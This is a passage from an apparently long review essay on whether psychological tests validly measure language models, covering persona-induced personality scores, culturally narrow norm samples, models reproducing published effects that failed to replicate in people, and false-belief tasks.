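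We can learn little from these results about a trait of the model itself. Suppose a model's score under each prompt is the model's own baseline plus an effect of the prompt. The baseline is the same under all 1,250 prompts, so it cannot affect any correlation across them. Adding half a point to every extraversion score, for example, would leave the correlation of 0.90 unchanged. The correlations show that a description that makes the model answer like an extravert on one questionnaire has a similar effect on the other. Some of the agreement may instead come from the changes in instructions and answer format, which were the same for both questionnaires.

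The posts have the same limitation. An instruction to be extremely talkative affects both the questionnaire answers and the posts, so the two should agree if the model follows instructions well. A skilled actor given the same descriptions could produce matching questionnaires and posts, whatever the actor's own personality. The comparison with people is also uneven because the prompts covered the full range of trait levels, from extremely low to extremely high, and a wider range tends to raise correlations.

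Serapio-García and colleagues' own explanation fits this reading. They suggest that models emulate personality using the same mechanisms that help them follow instructions and understand language, and call the result "synthetic" personality. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, likewise contrasts this easily steered personality with stable human dispositions.

Skill at portraying people is still worth measuring. A company that gives its chatbot a cheerful persona could use such a test to check whether the persona affects what the chatbot writes. The persona may not affect what the chatbot decides, though, as Han and colleagues found with their agreeableness prompts.

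Researchers could use the same design to learn about the models by comparing their baselines, since all 18 received the same 1,250 prompts. If one model scored as more agreeable than another under nearly every description, even after correction for response bias, it would have a tendency that persists across roles. Researchers could then test whether that tendency also appears when the model has no persona.

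### Whether the simulated people differ from one another

Persona studies also assume that the personas form a varied population. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, tested this by comparing variation within personas with variation between them. Each of 150 personas named the colour it most associated with each of 199 words, and did so twice. When real people do this, one person's two answers are usually more alike than the answers of two different people. If a persona's two answers differ as much as the answers of two personas do, the personas behave like one respondent sampled many times.

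Murthy and colleagues created the simulated people by raising the temperature or adding persona prompts. None of the ten models came close to human diversity on this task or a second one, judging which animals or politicians are most alike. They also compared five pairs of related models. One model in each pair had been trained further on people's or another AI model's preferences about its answers, and that model was generally less diverse. All ten models were small, with 7 billion parameters, so the effect may differ in current models.

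Training of this kind could therefore make a model's own answers more consistent while making it worse at representing a population. A sample of 1,000 personas may contain far fewer than 1,000 distinct respondents, which researchers can check for by asking each persona the same question twice.

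## Tests built on a narrow slice of humanity

A trait score places a respondent within a population. For most psychological tests, that population has been people in a few rich countries, very often students. In *The Weirdest People in the World?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) called such people WEIRD (Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic) and argued that psychologists had treated them as typical of the species.

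Henrich and colleagues cite an analysis of leading journals in six branches of psychology from 2003 to 2007. Ninety-six percent of participants came from Western industrialised countries, which have 12 percent of the world's population, and 68 percent came from the United States. In the top journal of social psychology, two-thirds of the American samples consisted only of psychology undergraduates. Articles still drew conclusions about "people" or "humans". Henrich and colleagues also reviewed comparisons between societies on visual illusions, fairness, moral reasoning and other topics. They found large differences, and participants from WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) societies were frequently at the extreme.

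Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010), in *The weirdest people in the world?*, left out personality traits and values because psychologists already expected those to vary between societies. Their evidence therefore doesn't show a problem with Big Five questionnaires. Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes, but also weird experiments*, warned against reading too much into the differences found between societies. People in different societies may behave differently in economic games because they interpret the situation differently, even if their psychology is much the same.

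### Norms, items and constructs

Someone who calls a personality test culturally biased could mean three things. First, average levels of the trait may differ. If the average Kenyan really is more or less extraverted than the average American, the test still works, but researchers need local averages. Second, items may work differently, as when "reserved" suggests shyness in one place and modesty in another. People with the same level of the trait then get different scores, which is a failure of measurement invariance. Third, the construct may not exist in every society. If talkativeness, energy and assertiveness don't rise and fall together in some society, no translation of the test will measure extraversion there.

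*How Universal Is the Big Five?* (Gurven, von Rueden and colleagues, 2013) provides some of the best evidence that the Big Five are not universal. The researchers tested 632 adults among the Tsimane, who farm, hunt and fish in the Bolivian Amazon and had on average 1.2 years of schooling. An interviewer read out 43 of the 44 items of the Big Five Inventory, and participants answered on a five-point scale illustrated with drawings. Cronbach's alpha ranged from 0.31 for neuroticism to 0.69 for conscientiousness. The researchers then rotated the Tsimane factors to match those of 2,793 American students as closely as possible. The average congruence was 0.62, where 1 means identical patterns of loadings and 0.90 is the usual benchmark. Instead of five traits, they found two reasonably clear factors, which they called prosociality and industriousness.

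Their confirmatory analysis also showed poor fit, with a CFI of 0.72, but Peereboom and colleagues found that the fit was little better for British adults' answers to a different questionnaire.

Some of the trouble came from the items. "Reserved" and "talkative" are meant to be opposites, but among the Tsimane both were positively associated with the prosocial factor. Gurven and colleagues think people took "reserved" to mean not boasting, which the Tsimane admire. The Tsimane language has no word for art, so the translators described "few artistic interests" as not liking to play music, sing, tell stories or draw. They dropped "has an active imagination" because they couldn't find a phrase that people understood consistently.

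The researchers tried several ways to recover the five traits. Congruence was no better among Tsimane who had been to school or spoke Spanish, or after a correction for acquiescence. Leaving out the reverse-keyed items raised it to 0.76. When 430 people rated their spouses instead of themselves, it was 0.56. These results make it more plausible that the five traits are a local construct, but all of the checks used the same translated items, so they can't rule out a problem with the items.

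Laajaj, Macours and colleagues (2019), in *Challenges to capture the big five personality traits in non-WEIRD populations*, point more toward the items and how people answer them. They analysed surveys of 94,751 people in 23 low- and middle-income countries, mostly collected by interviewers. For 14 countries, they could compare the interview answers with those that volunteers gave to the same 15 items on a personality-test website. The table gives the congruence with a sample of 642 American adults.

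| Country | Interviews | Website |
|---|---|---|
| Bolivia | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Colombia | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Kenya | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Sri Lanka | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Vietnam | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| Average of all 14 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

The five traits appeared clearly on the website, which suggests that they don't exist only in the West. Laajaj and colleagues conclude that the Big Five "may well be universal" but are hard to detect with ordinary surveys. Interviewers are part of the problem. When the researchers randomly assigned interviewers in Kenya, the interviewer's identity explained 9 percent of the variation in scores.

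However, 81 percent of the website's visitors had been to college, compared with 25 percent of the people interviewed, and the visitors answered in English, Spanish, German or Dutch. Education alone doesn't seem to explain the gap, because congruence was still 0.73 among college-educated people in the interviews. But people who seek out a personality test online may have more in common with Americans than their neighbours do.

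Poor measurement can lead to wrong conclusions about what a trait predicts. Conscientiousness predicts earnings in the United States, but it was not a significant predictor in 10 of the 14 countries. It was also the trait whose items most often grouped with the wrong factor, so the scores may not have measured it. The result is therefore weak evidence that being organised doesn't raise earnings in those 10 countries.

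### The evidence for general traits

Other evidence favours the Big Five. Gurven and colleagues describe a 50-country study by McCrae and others in which average congruence fell below 0.90 only in India, Morocco, Botswana and Nigeria, although the raters were college students. *The Big Five and Big Two personality factors in Mongolia* cites a study with nearly representative samples from 19 countries, where the items grouped in the same way and had similar loadings. The intercepts were not fully equivalent, so comparisons of national averages are less secure. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review of personality tests, reports comparable loadings across 31 countries for every trait except neuroticism.

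Defenders of the pattern can accept some exceptions. *Conceptual and methodological issues in the study of the personality-and-culture relationship* calls personality structure a "near universal", meaning that it holds in most societies, so the Tsimane could be an exception. *Personality traits across countries* finds that women report higher neuroticism and agreeableness than men across 56 cultures, which would be surprising if the scales measured something unrelated in each place.

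Sceptics argue that researchers have mostly looked for the Big Five traits they expected. According to *The Khoekhoegowab Personality Inventory*, the model came from studies of personality words in the United States, Germany and the Netherlands, and later studies in over a dozen languages often tested only for the same five traits. A translated Big Five questionnaire can't reveal a trait it has no items for. Researchers in China who began with local descriptions found an additional factor, "tradition", and studies that start from local vocabulary often fail to find openness, one of the five.

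The five traits seem to summarize personality fairly well among educated people in many countries. The evidence is much weaker that they do so for people with little schooling, or that average scores can be compared between countries.

### The people behind "the human average"

Researchers who say a model is more agreeable than "humans" are comparing the model with a norm sample, the group whose answers supply the average. For the Big Five, this sample is often American students, American adults or volunteers from personality-test websites. For values, researchers usually use the World Values Survey, which has representative samples of adults from more than 60 countries.

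The choice of norm sample can reverse a conclusion. Suppose a model scores 3.9 for agreeableness. That score is half a standard deviation above average in a sample with a mean of 3.6 and a standard deviation of 0.6, but 0.4 standard deviations below average in a sample with a mean of 4.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) asked which people a language model resembles. They gave one of OpenAI's GPT models the World Values Survey, collected 1,000 answers to each question and compared them with answers from 94,278 people in 65 nations. For each nation, they measured similarity by correlating the model's average answers with people's average answers across the questions. In the 49 nations with data on cultural distance from the United States, the correlation between similarity and distance was −0.70, so the model resembled people less the further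 their culture was from America's.

They also gave the model sets of three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", and asked which two were most closely related. People in WEIRD societies tend to pair hair with beard, which belong to the same category, while people elsewhere more often pair hair with shampoo, which are used together. The model's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

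A correlation of −0.70 shows which nations the model resembled more, but not how closely it resembled any of them. The same figure could arise if similarity fell from 0.9 in the United States to 0.7 in the most distant country, or from 0.3 to 0.1. Atari and colleagues found that the model was an outlier compared with all the human populations on some dimensions.

"Western" may also be the wrong description. *Whose Values Prevail?* (Qi, Papyshev and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-3.5 Instruct with 64 countries and territories on 47 questions from the same survey, and measured each part of WEIRD separately. National income best predicted how closely the model's answers matched a population's. Being Western also predicted a closer match, but education, industry and democracy made no clear difference after accounting for the other factors. The model represented East Asia and Russia fairly well.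 Telling it to answer as an average person from a particular country improved the match only slightly.

### Changing the role, the wording or the language

Those models are long out of date, and newer work examines how much a cultural profile depends on the test. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 224 short scenarios, each with two defensible options. Half contrast religious with secular values, and half contrast obedience with "emancipative" values such as autonomy and equality. A model's score is the share of its answers that favour the secular or emancipative option.

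The average score was 80 percent when models judged someone else's behaviour and 57 percent when they acted on a user's behalf. It was 76 percent for scenarios about family and 55 percent for those about science. Each role had its own scenarios, so the scenarios themselves may account for some of the difference between roles. On the obedience scenarios, scores differed between roles by 46 percentage points for GigaChat 2 Max but only 7 for DeepSeek v3.2.

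The models' rankings were steadier than their scores, especially at the extremes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role, but T-Lite ranged from 4th to 19th on the obedience scenarios. A researcher could therefore be fairly confident that Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives more emancipative answers than most other models, but a single percentage would mean little without a description of the scenarios.

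Language had little effect when eleven models also answered a Russian translation. Their scores moved by an average of about 3 percentage points on the obedience scenarios and 4 on the religious ones. In an earlier study with six models and five languages, Didenko and colleagues found that changing the language often altered the answers more than changing the model did. They think the results differ because the earlier study used brief questions about attitudes and the newer one uses concrete situations. That is plausible, but the studies also used different models and different theories of culture.

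Rewording survey items to avoid contamination can also make the answers less stable. Didenko and colleagues cite a study by Nguyen and Ahmad in which the least stable item became more stable when the researchers restored the original survey wording. They also cite STONIC, a study that compared open-weight models' answers to a values questionnaire with their free-text responses to situations. The rank correlation between a model's two value profiles was typically only 0.04.

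GYROval has its own weakness in the order of its answer options. The secular or emancipative option came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where a word-based check could identify it, and the main experiment never varied the order. A model that tends to choose the second option would therefore look secular and emancipative. A small pilot found no substantial order effect, but the researchers didn't record its size.

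No people answered the scenarios, so GYROval can't show which population a model resembles. Using the original human index would not fully solve this. Didenko and colleagues cite an analysis by Sokolov, who found that the index of emancipative values lacks measurement invariance across cultural zones and countries, except in its "pro-choice" part. Christian Welzel, who created the index, thinks strict invariance is too demanding a standard. But if Sokolov is right, a gap between a model's score and a country's average would be hard to interpret even if the model answered exactly as a person would.

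### Why a model has no norm group

A psychologist who tests a woman in Lima can compare her with Peruvian adults of her age and education. A language model has no nationality or schooling to determine its comparison group. Its developer trained it on text by people in many societies, in very unequal amounts, and then on examples and ratings of good answers. Testing it in Russian doesn't make it a Russian respondent. Researchers can still compare a model with Americans, as they might compare Norwegians with Americans, if they specify the comparison group.

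If the model does look Western, the training text is one of several possible causes. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) points out that people outside WEIRD countries are less likely to use the internet or to have writing that AI companies can easily obtain. Qi and colleagues found some support for this explanation. A country's internet freedom partly explained why the model matched rich and Western populations better, but it left much of that pattern unexplained, and internet freedom is only a rough stand-in for a country's share of the training text.

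The later training could also be responsible, since companies choose whose ratings to use and which answers to reward. Researchers could check by testing the same model before and after that training. If the model's answers were already closest to those of people in rich countries before it, the ratings could not be the original cause.

The test itself can make a model look Western. Suppose a survey asks how important religion is in the respondent's life, and a model answers "not at all important" because it is a computer program. The scorer would count this answer as a sign of secular values, as they would if a Swede gave it, even though it doesn't show any view on whether people should be religious.

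Translation can have similar effects, even in people. Research cited by Gurven and colleagues found that bilinguals understood "has an active imagination" differently in Spanish and English. In Zimbabwe, a Big Five questionnaire worked slightly better in English than in Shona, which lacks words for some of the English terms. A model whose score changes between languages may therefore be responding to a real difference in the questions. To find out, researchers could give both versions to bilingual people and see whether their scores change by as much as the model's.

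## When models reproduce published effects that failed to replicate in people

Researchers who run psychology experiments on a language model usually compare the results with published findings from people and count agreement as a success. But psychologists have repeated many published experiments with new participants and not found the original effect. A model that reproduces one of those effects agrees with the published study but not with how people behaved when the experiment was repeated.

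### Which effects survived in people

In *Many Labs 2*, Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) repeated 28 experiments from social and cognitive psychology with 15,305 participants from 36 countries and territories. They asked the original researchers for materials and advice, and other experts reviewed the plans before any data were collected. They counted an effect as replicated if the combined samples showed a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original.

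Fifteen of the 28 effects met this standard at the usual 5 percent level, and 14 did after correction for the number of tests. The median Cohen's d (the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers within the groups) fell from 0.60 to 0.15. When an effect failed to replicate, it failed in nearly every sample, so differences between the participants are unlikely to explain the failures.

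Klein and colleagues didn't choose the 28 experiments at random, so their replication rate of one half is not an estimate for psychology as a whole. But other projects have had similar results. The Center for Open Science's *28 classic and contemporary psychology findings replicated in more than 60 laboratories* (2018) reports that 90 of 190 findings replicated across six large projects.

Three of the failures matter for the studies of models below:

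- In 2001, Rottenstreich and Hsee asked people to choose between a kiss from their favourite film star and $50. The kiss attracted 70 percent when either prize was only a 1 percent chance, and 35 percent when it was certain. In the replication, the figures were 47 and 51 percent.
- In 1991, Schwarz and colleagues found that people's satisfaction with their relationship and with life as a whole correlated at 0.67 if the relationship question came first and 0.32 if it came second. The replication found 0.38 and 0.44.
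- In 1993, Shafir described a custody dispute between an average parent and one with more extreme good and bad points. When asked whom to award custody to, 64 percent chose the extreme parent, but when asked whom to deny it to, 55 percent also chose the extreme parent. The replication found 45.5 and 47.6 percent.

With thousands of participants per experiment, the replications estimated these effects precisely enough to show that they were absent or tiny under the conditions tested, though a failed replication can't prove that an effect never occurs.

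### How a model could show an effect that people don't

Suppose a model picks the extreme parent both when asked who should be awarded custody and when asked who should be denied it. It may have learned Shafir's result from his paper or from one of the many texts that describe it, which would be contamination. It may instead have learned what people generally expect of one another. Psychologists publish and retell findings partly because they make sense as stories, and a model trained on those stories could produce the expected behaviour without having read about the experiment. The wording of the question may also hint at the answer the researcher wants. Psychologists call such hints demand characteristics and worry about them in studies of people too.

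A habit of choosing by position could produce the same result. A respondent who always picks the second parent will award custody to that parent when asked one question and deny it when asked the other. If the extreme parent always comes second, this looks like Shafir's effect. Klein and colleagues did not vary the order of the parents, so a slight preference for one position might also explain why people picked the extreme parent less than half the time for both questions.

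### GPT-3.5 and the Many Labs 2 experiments

Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, tested GPT-3.5 on 14 of the 28 experiments, leaving out those that needed pictures, handwriting or comparisons between countries. They ran each one about 1,000 times at a temperature of 1.

In six experiments, nearly every run gave the same answer to a key question, which made the planned analysis impossible. Park and colleagues call this the "correct answer" effect, because the model answered questions of taste or morality as if they had one right answer. The six included the film star's kiss and a trolley dilemma about sacrificing one person to save five. In another, GPT-3.5 described itself as politically conservative in 99.6 percent of runs. When the researchers reversed the order of the options, it described itself as liberal in 99.3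 percent.

The table gives Cohen's d for six of the other eight experiments. A negative value means that the effect went in the opposite direction.

| Effect | Original | Many Labs 2 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A $45 scarf seems a more generous gift than a $55 coat | 0.69 | 0.78 | 9.25 |
| People expect others to handle a traffic ticket as they would | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.27 |
| Coming to class unprepared seems to raise the chance of being called on | 0.39 | 0.18 | −2.49 |
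| Calling people "consumers" lowers trust in them | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| People both award and deny custody to the extreme parent | 0.35 | −0.13 | 2.11 |
| Reading about order in nature makes people keener to pursue their goals | 0.49 | −0.02 | 0.06 |

The first four effects replicated in people and the last two did not. The remaining two experiments, which compared correlations, also failed to replicate in people. GPT-3.5 did not show Schwarz's question-order effect. In the other experiment, on disgust and disapproval of homosexuality, its result was in the opposite direction to the original.

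GPT-3.5 therefore showed two of the four effects that people show and one of the four that they don't, so it was clearly not just repeating whatever was in the literature. The custody effect could come from any of the causes above, and the reversal of the model's political identity makes the position of the options a serious candidate. But position can't explain everything, because most of the model's near-uniform answers persisted when the order of the options changed.

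The scoring rule also ignores how closely the effect sizes match. The "consumers" effect counts as a miss because 0.11 was not quite significant with about 1,000 runs, although it is almost exactly what Klein and colleagues found in people. The gift effect was about 12 times too large but counts as a success.

### Why uniform answers inflate an effect

In Many Labs 2, people rated the generosity of the person giving the scarf at 5.50 on average and the person giving the coat at 4.61. The standard deviation within the groups was about 1.14, so the effect size d was 0.89 / 1.14, or 0.78. If a model gave the same two averages with a standard deviation of only 0.1, d would be 8.9. The model's ratings would be no more sensitive to the gift than people's, because the increase in d would come entirely from the smaller standard deviation.

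The same arithmetic makes trivial differences statistically significant. If rewording a question moves a model's average answer by 0.02 points, the difference is highly significant with 500 runs per version and a standard deviation of 0.1. With the same number of runs but people's standard deviation of 1.14, it would be undetectable.

Lowering the temperature makes this worse because it can also enlarge the numerator. Suppose a model chooses between 4 and 5 on a rating scale. At a temperature of 1, it answers 5 with a probability of 60 percent in one condition and 40 percent in the other. Its averages are 4.6 and 4.4, and d is 0.41. With only the temperature changed, to 0.1, the odds favoring the more likely answer in each condition rise from 1.5:1 to about 58:1 (1.5 to the tenth power). The averages become 4.98 and 4.02, and d rises to about 7.5.

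Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, ran text-only experiments from Many Labs 2 on GPT-4o and three small open models, with 1,000 answers per set-up. At temperatures of 0.1 and 0.5, 12 effect sizes exceeded 4 and the largest was 21.6, whereas the largest combined effect in Many Labs 2 was about 1.8. In three cases, changing the temperature turned a significant effect into a significant one in the opposite direction.

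Even at a sensible sampling temperature, Cohen's d means something different for a model than for people, because the spread in people's answers comes largely from differences between individuals, which are absent across runs of one model. Researchers could avoid much of the confusion by also reporting the difference in scale points.

### Replicating hundreds of effects at once

Two larger projects compared models with published results without collecting new human data. Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?*, ran 154 scenario experiments from 50 articles in leading psychology and management journals on GPT-4, using samples 1.5 times the original size. Yeykelis, Pichai and colleagues (2024), in *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication*, ran 45 marketing experiments on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which answered as 19,447 personas matched to the original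 samples. A main effect is the effect of one variable, such as a package's design, and an interaction occurs when that effect depends on another variable, such as the buyer's age.

| | Cui and colleagues | Yeykelis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main effects reproduced | 317 of 417 (76%) | 84 of 111 (76%) |
| Interactions reproduced | 39 of 83 (47%) | 6 of 22 (27%) |

The two rows are not quite comparable across studies, because Yeykelis and colleagues also counted a match when neither the original result nor the model's was significant.

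A model that reacts strongly to every change in wording would match a fair share of published effects by chance. GPT-4 gave significant results in 86 percent of all main-effect tests, so if the directions had been random, it would have matched about 43 percent of the originals. It matched 76 percent, so its responses do carry some information about which way people's answers go. The margin was smaller for interactions, where it matched 47 percent and chance would have given 33 percent.

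GPT-4 also produced a significant main effect in 71.6 percent of the cases where the original study reported none. Its effects, converted to correlations, were on average 1.43 times the size of the originals, and only 19 percent of its confidence intervals contained the original value. Yeykelis and colleagues' results were similar. Of 24 findings with an original p value above 0.1, meaning no real sign of an effect, the personas also produced a nonsignificant result in only 10.

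Cui and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may be picking up weak effects that noisy human samples missed, though they warn that these could equally be false positives. Many Labs 2 gives some reason to prefer the false-positive explanation. Its samples were typically more than 60 times as large as the originals and should have revealed weak effects, but many of its estimates were still close to zero.

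They also cite GPT-4's narrower confidence intervals, found in 97 percent of comparisons, as confirmation that its answers are more uniform. Larger samples explain part of the narrowing, since 1.5 times as many respondents would narrow an interval by about 18 percent even if the answers varied just as much.

A high rate of agreement with the literature may be a bad sign. If only 50 of 100 published effects would replicate in people, a model that reproduces 76 of them must reproduce at least 26 that people don't show. If 85 would replicate, as in an earlier Many Labs project that Cui and colleagues cite, all 76 could be sound. Nobody has repeated all these experiments with people, so we can't tell from the 76 percent which case applies.

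### Whether models can pick out the effects that fail

Saynova and colleagues tried to use models to separate effects that replicate in people from effects that don't. They tested models on 14 experiments, of which nine had replicated and five had not. Their main score, F1, combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the effects shown by a model that had also replicated in people, and recall is the share of the replicated effects that the model showed. Precision is more relevant here because it falls when a model shows failed effects. A model that showed all 14 effects would have a precision of 9/14, or 0.64.

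The small open models often had a precision of 1, meaning that they showed none of the failed effects. GPT-4o's precision was 0.75 at a temperature of 0.1, 0.80 at 0.5 and 0.40 at 1. These figures rest on very few experiments, because the researchers dropped any in which a model refused or gave too many unusable answers. Combining precision with recall gives the counts:

| Model and temperature | Sound effects shown | Failed effects shown |
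|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 0.5 | 4 of 7 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-4o, 1 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 4 |
| Mistral 7B, 1 | 5 of 7 | 1 of 4 |

The fall from 0.80 to 0.40 reflects two fewer sound effects and two more failed ones. This change shows that the 0.80 is unreliable, but it is too small to establish that higher temperatures make GPT-4o worse.

Uniform answers also make the models look better at rejecting failed effects than they are. When a model's answers varied too little to calculate an effect, Saynova and colleagues counted it as not showing the effect. A model that gave the same answer to everything would therefore "reject" all five failed effects, but also all nine sound ones. Mistral's result at a temperature of 1 is more encouraging because the model also showed most of the sound effects.

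### Small changes in wording that change the meaning

Many psychology experiments depend on changing a few words, such as "award" to "deny" in Shafir's experiment. A model that responds to the familiar parts of a text may overlook the change. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested this with moral judgements. Dillion and colleagues had earlier found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's moral ratings and people's.

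The researchers altered 30 of the same scenarios slightly so that the meaning of each one changed. They had 374 Americans rate either the original or the altered versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both versions. One was Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B that its developers had trained further on about 10 million human responses from 160 experiments.

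| Scenario | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | −2.94 | −3.90 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shave him | 0.48 | −3.82 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 | 3.86 |
| Campaigning to release rightfully convicted prisoners | −1.35 | 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats | −2.78 | −3.96 |
| Setting traps to kill rats | 1.24 | −1.59 |

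All four models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or more on the original scenarios, but only at 0.46 to 0.64 on the altered ones. People's ratings of the two versions correlated at only 0.54, whereas GPT-4o-mini's correlated at 0.99, which suggests that the changes hardly affected its ratings. Llama's and Centaur's ratings changed more, with correlations of 0.80 and 0.83, and the difference from people on this measure was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Centaur's training on millions of human responses made little difference.

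The models may have treated the odder sentences as typing errors, although the instructions said they were not. The models are also old, and current ones may well read more accurately. Still, a correlation of 0.97 on familiar scenarios did not predict how the models would do on unfamiliar ones. Someone using GPT-4o-mini to compare attitudes to the two groups of prisoners would have concluded that guilt does not affect people's attitudes.

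### Separating memory from prediction

Both large projects checked for contamination, but only lightly. Cui and colleagues asked GPT-4 for details of several articles, which it couldn't supply, and argued that its training data would not usually include paywalled papers. Yeykelis and colleagues asked Claude whether it knew the papers. For five of the papers, they also had ten personas pick the genuine passage from a set that included three paraphrases. For four papers, every persona chose the same wrong passage. For the fifth, three of the ten chose correctly, which is about what guessing would produce.

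These checks make it unlikely that the models had memorised the text of the papers. A model could still have learned the findings from abstracts, press releases and news stories, which are free to read and rarely repeat a paper's exact words.

Human participants may also have heard of famous experiments. In Klein and colleagues' version of one trolley dilemma, about 55 percent of those who answered a question about familiarity said they already knew the task. The effect was almost the same for those who knew it (0.24) and those who didn't (0.27). Psychologists can make this comparison by asking participants whether they know the task, but to make it for a language model, researchers would have to train a copy without the relevant texts.

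Newer models can come closer to people's effect sizes. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, used data from 522 people who rated the accuracy of political headlines, some with a credibility label from an AI system. The models ran at a temperature of 0, but their ratings still varied because each prompt described a real participant. After setting aside the other factors in the analysis, the labels explained about 0.3 percent of the variation in people's ratings, compared with 0.2 percent for GPT-5.2 and 16.8 percent for Llama 3.2, a much smaller model. Inflated effects are therefore avoidable, but the experiment can't show whether a model remembered the effect or predicted it, since most readers would guess that a label saying "Accurate" makes a headline seem more accurate.

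A better test would use experiments whose results were unpublished when the model's training ended. Some should have found no effect, because otherwise a model that always produces an effect would get a perfect score. If the model did much worse on the new experiments than on older ones of the same kind, the likely reason would be that it had memorized the older results. If it did equally well, it must have learned something more general, though that could still be how people expect others to behave. To check, researchers could ask a separate group of people to guess the results and then look at the experiments they got wrong. A model that makes the same wrong predictions has learned what people believe about one another.

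That might be good enough for forecasting. Besides answering as participants, models can predict the outcome of an experiment from outside. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025), a review of language models in social research, lists a project by Hewitt and colleagues that used GPT-4 to predict 476 effects from 70 survey experiments. Human experts make similar forecasts, and the Center for Open Science reports that researchers could predict fairly accurately which of the Many Labs 2 findings would replicate. A correct forecast of the custody experiment doesn't show that the expert or model who made it is subject to the custody effect.

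### What a match with a published effect supports

When a model reproduces a published effect, the strength of that match as evidence about people depends on how often the model reproduces effects that replicated compared with effects that failed to. Suppose a published effect has a 50 percent chance of being real. By Saynova and colleagues' counts, a match from Mistral would raise that chance to about 74 percent (5/7 divided by the sum of 5/7 and 1/4). A match from GPT-4o would raise it to 63 percent at a temperature of 0.5 but lower it to 31 percent at a temperature of 1. These percentages are only illustrations because they come from so few experiments. Still, anyone who cites a match as evidence needs such figures, and a study that includes only effects that replicated can't provide them.

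A match is even weaker evidence about whether the model works as people do. Shafir explained his result by proposing that people give more weight to good points when choosing and to bad points when rejecting. Klein and colleagues' participants didn't show the effect, so GPT-3.5's result probably didn't come from weighing reasons the way people do. It could have come from memory, expectation, a hint in the wording or a preference for one position.

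Any of these could also produce an effect that people do show. GPT-3.5 agreed with people about the scarf and the coat, but its answers might have the same source as its answers about custody. The failed effect doesn't prove this, because a model can be right for a good reason in one experiment even if it was wrong for a bad one in another. But it does mean that agreement with people isn't enough to show that the reason was good. To find out, researchers would have to vary the order, wording and objects in the gift experiment and see whether the model's answers change when people's do.

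## What false-belief tasks measure in children, adults and models

Researchers have varied the wording and objects in tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. Early language models passed the standard tests but often failed slightly altered ones, and researchers disagreed about which result to trust. Psychologists had already argued for decades about what the same tests show in children.

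### The Sally-Anne task

In the standard test, a character called Sally puts a chocolate in her basket and leaves. While she is away, another character, Anne, moves it to a box. A child who has followed the story then has to say where Sally will look when she returns. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally still believes the chocolate is there. Four-year-olds usually get this right, and younger children usually don't.

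The test works only because Sally's belief is false. If the chocolate had stayed in the basket, a child could predict where Sally would look just from knowing where it was. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and others made this point in 1978, in response to a paper on whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. Many psychologists came to treat passing the test as a sign that a child has a theory of mind, and failing it as a sign that the child doesn't yet understand that beliefs can be wrong.

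Bloom and German (2000) rejected this use of the test in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, partly because passing requires other abilities. A child has to keep track of two characters, remember both locations, and understand that the question is where Sally will look, not where she should look. When researchers simplified the task, three-year-olds often passed.

The false-photograph task helps show how much these other demands matter. Someone photographs a scene, the scene changes, and the child has to say what the photograph shows. Nobody has a false belief, but three-year-olds fail this task too. They even fail a task without beliefs or photographs, in which they must remember where a marble is hidden while watching another marble move between a similar box and basket. Their trouble with Sally may come from a general difficulty in setting aside what they can see now.

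Bloom and German's other reason is that theory of mind includes more than false beliefs. In one study, two-year-olds who wanted help reaching a toy on a high shelf were more likely to name the toy and point to it if their parent had been absent when it was put there. These children seem to have taken into account what their parent knew, at an age when they would fail the Sally-Anne task.

Some of the best evidence that the task does measure something specific to beliefs came from several studies in which older autistic children passed the photograph and marble tasks but failed the Sally-Anne task. However, *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind* (Gernsbacher and Yergeau, 2019) lists several replication attempts that found no significant difference between autistic and non-autistic children on false-belief tasks. Deaf children and children with language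 impairments are also more likely to fail, and vocabulary is a better predictor of performance than whether a child is autistic. If the task depends this much on language, failing it is weak evidence of a problem with theory of mind in particular.

Bloom and German still thought that passing a false-belief task was informative, and wrote that it would be "big news" if a chimpanzee did so. Passing is less informative for a language model, which, unlike a chimpanzee, has been trained on thousands of stories about people who look for things in the wrong place.

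### Different tests of theory of mind barely agree

If several tests measure the same ability, people who do well on one should tend to do well on the others. Gernsbacher and Yergeau report that the average correlation between two common tests, Strange Stories and Reading the Mind in the Eyes, was only 0.089 across 27 samples. In Strange Stories, people explain why a character said something that wasn't literally true, such as a lie or an ironic remark. In Reading the Mind in the Eyes, they look at photographs of eyes and choose the word that best describes what the person is thinking or feeling.

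Noise in the tests explains little of this low correlation. *Reliability of Theory of Mind Tasks in Schizophrenia, ASD, and Nonclinical Populations* (Tsui, Wong and colleagues, 2024) cites an internal consistency of 0.73 for the Eyes test and 0.63 for a revised Strange Stories test. With those figures, the usual correction for unreliability raises the correlation to only about 0.13.

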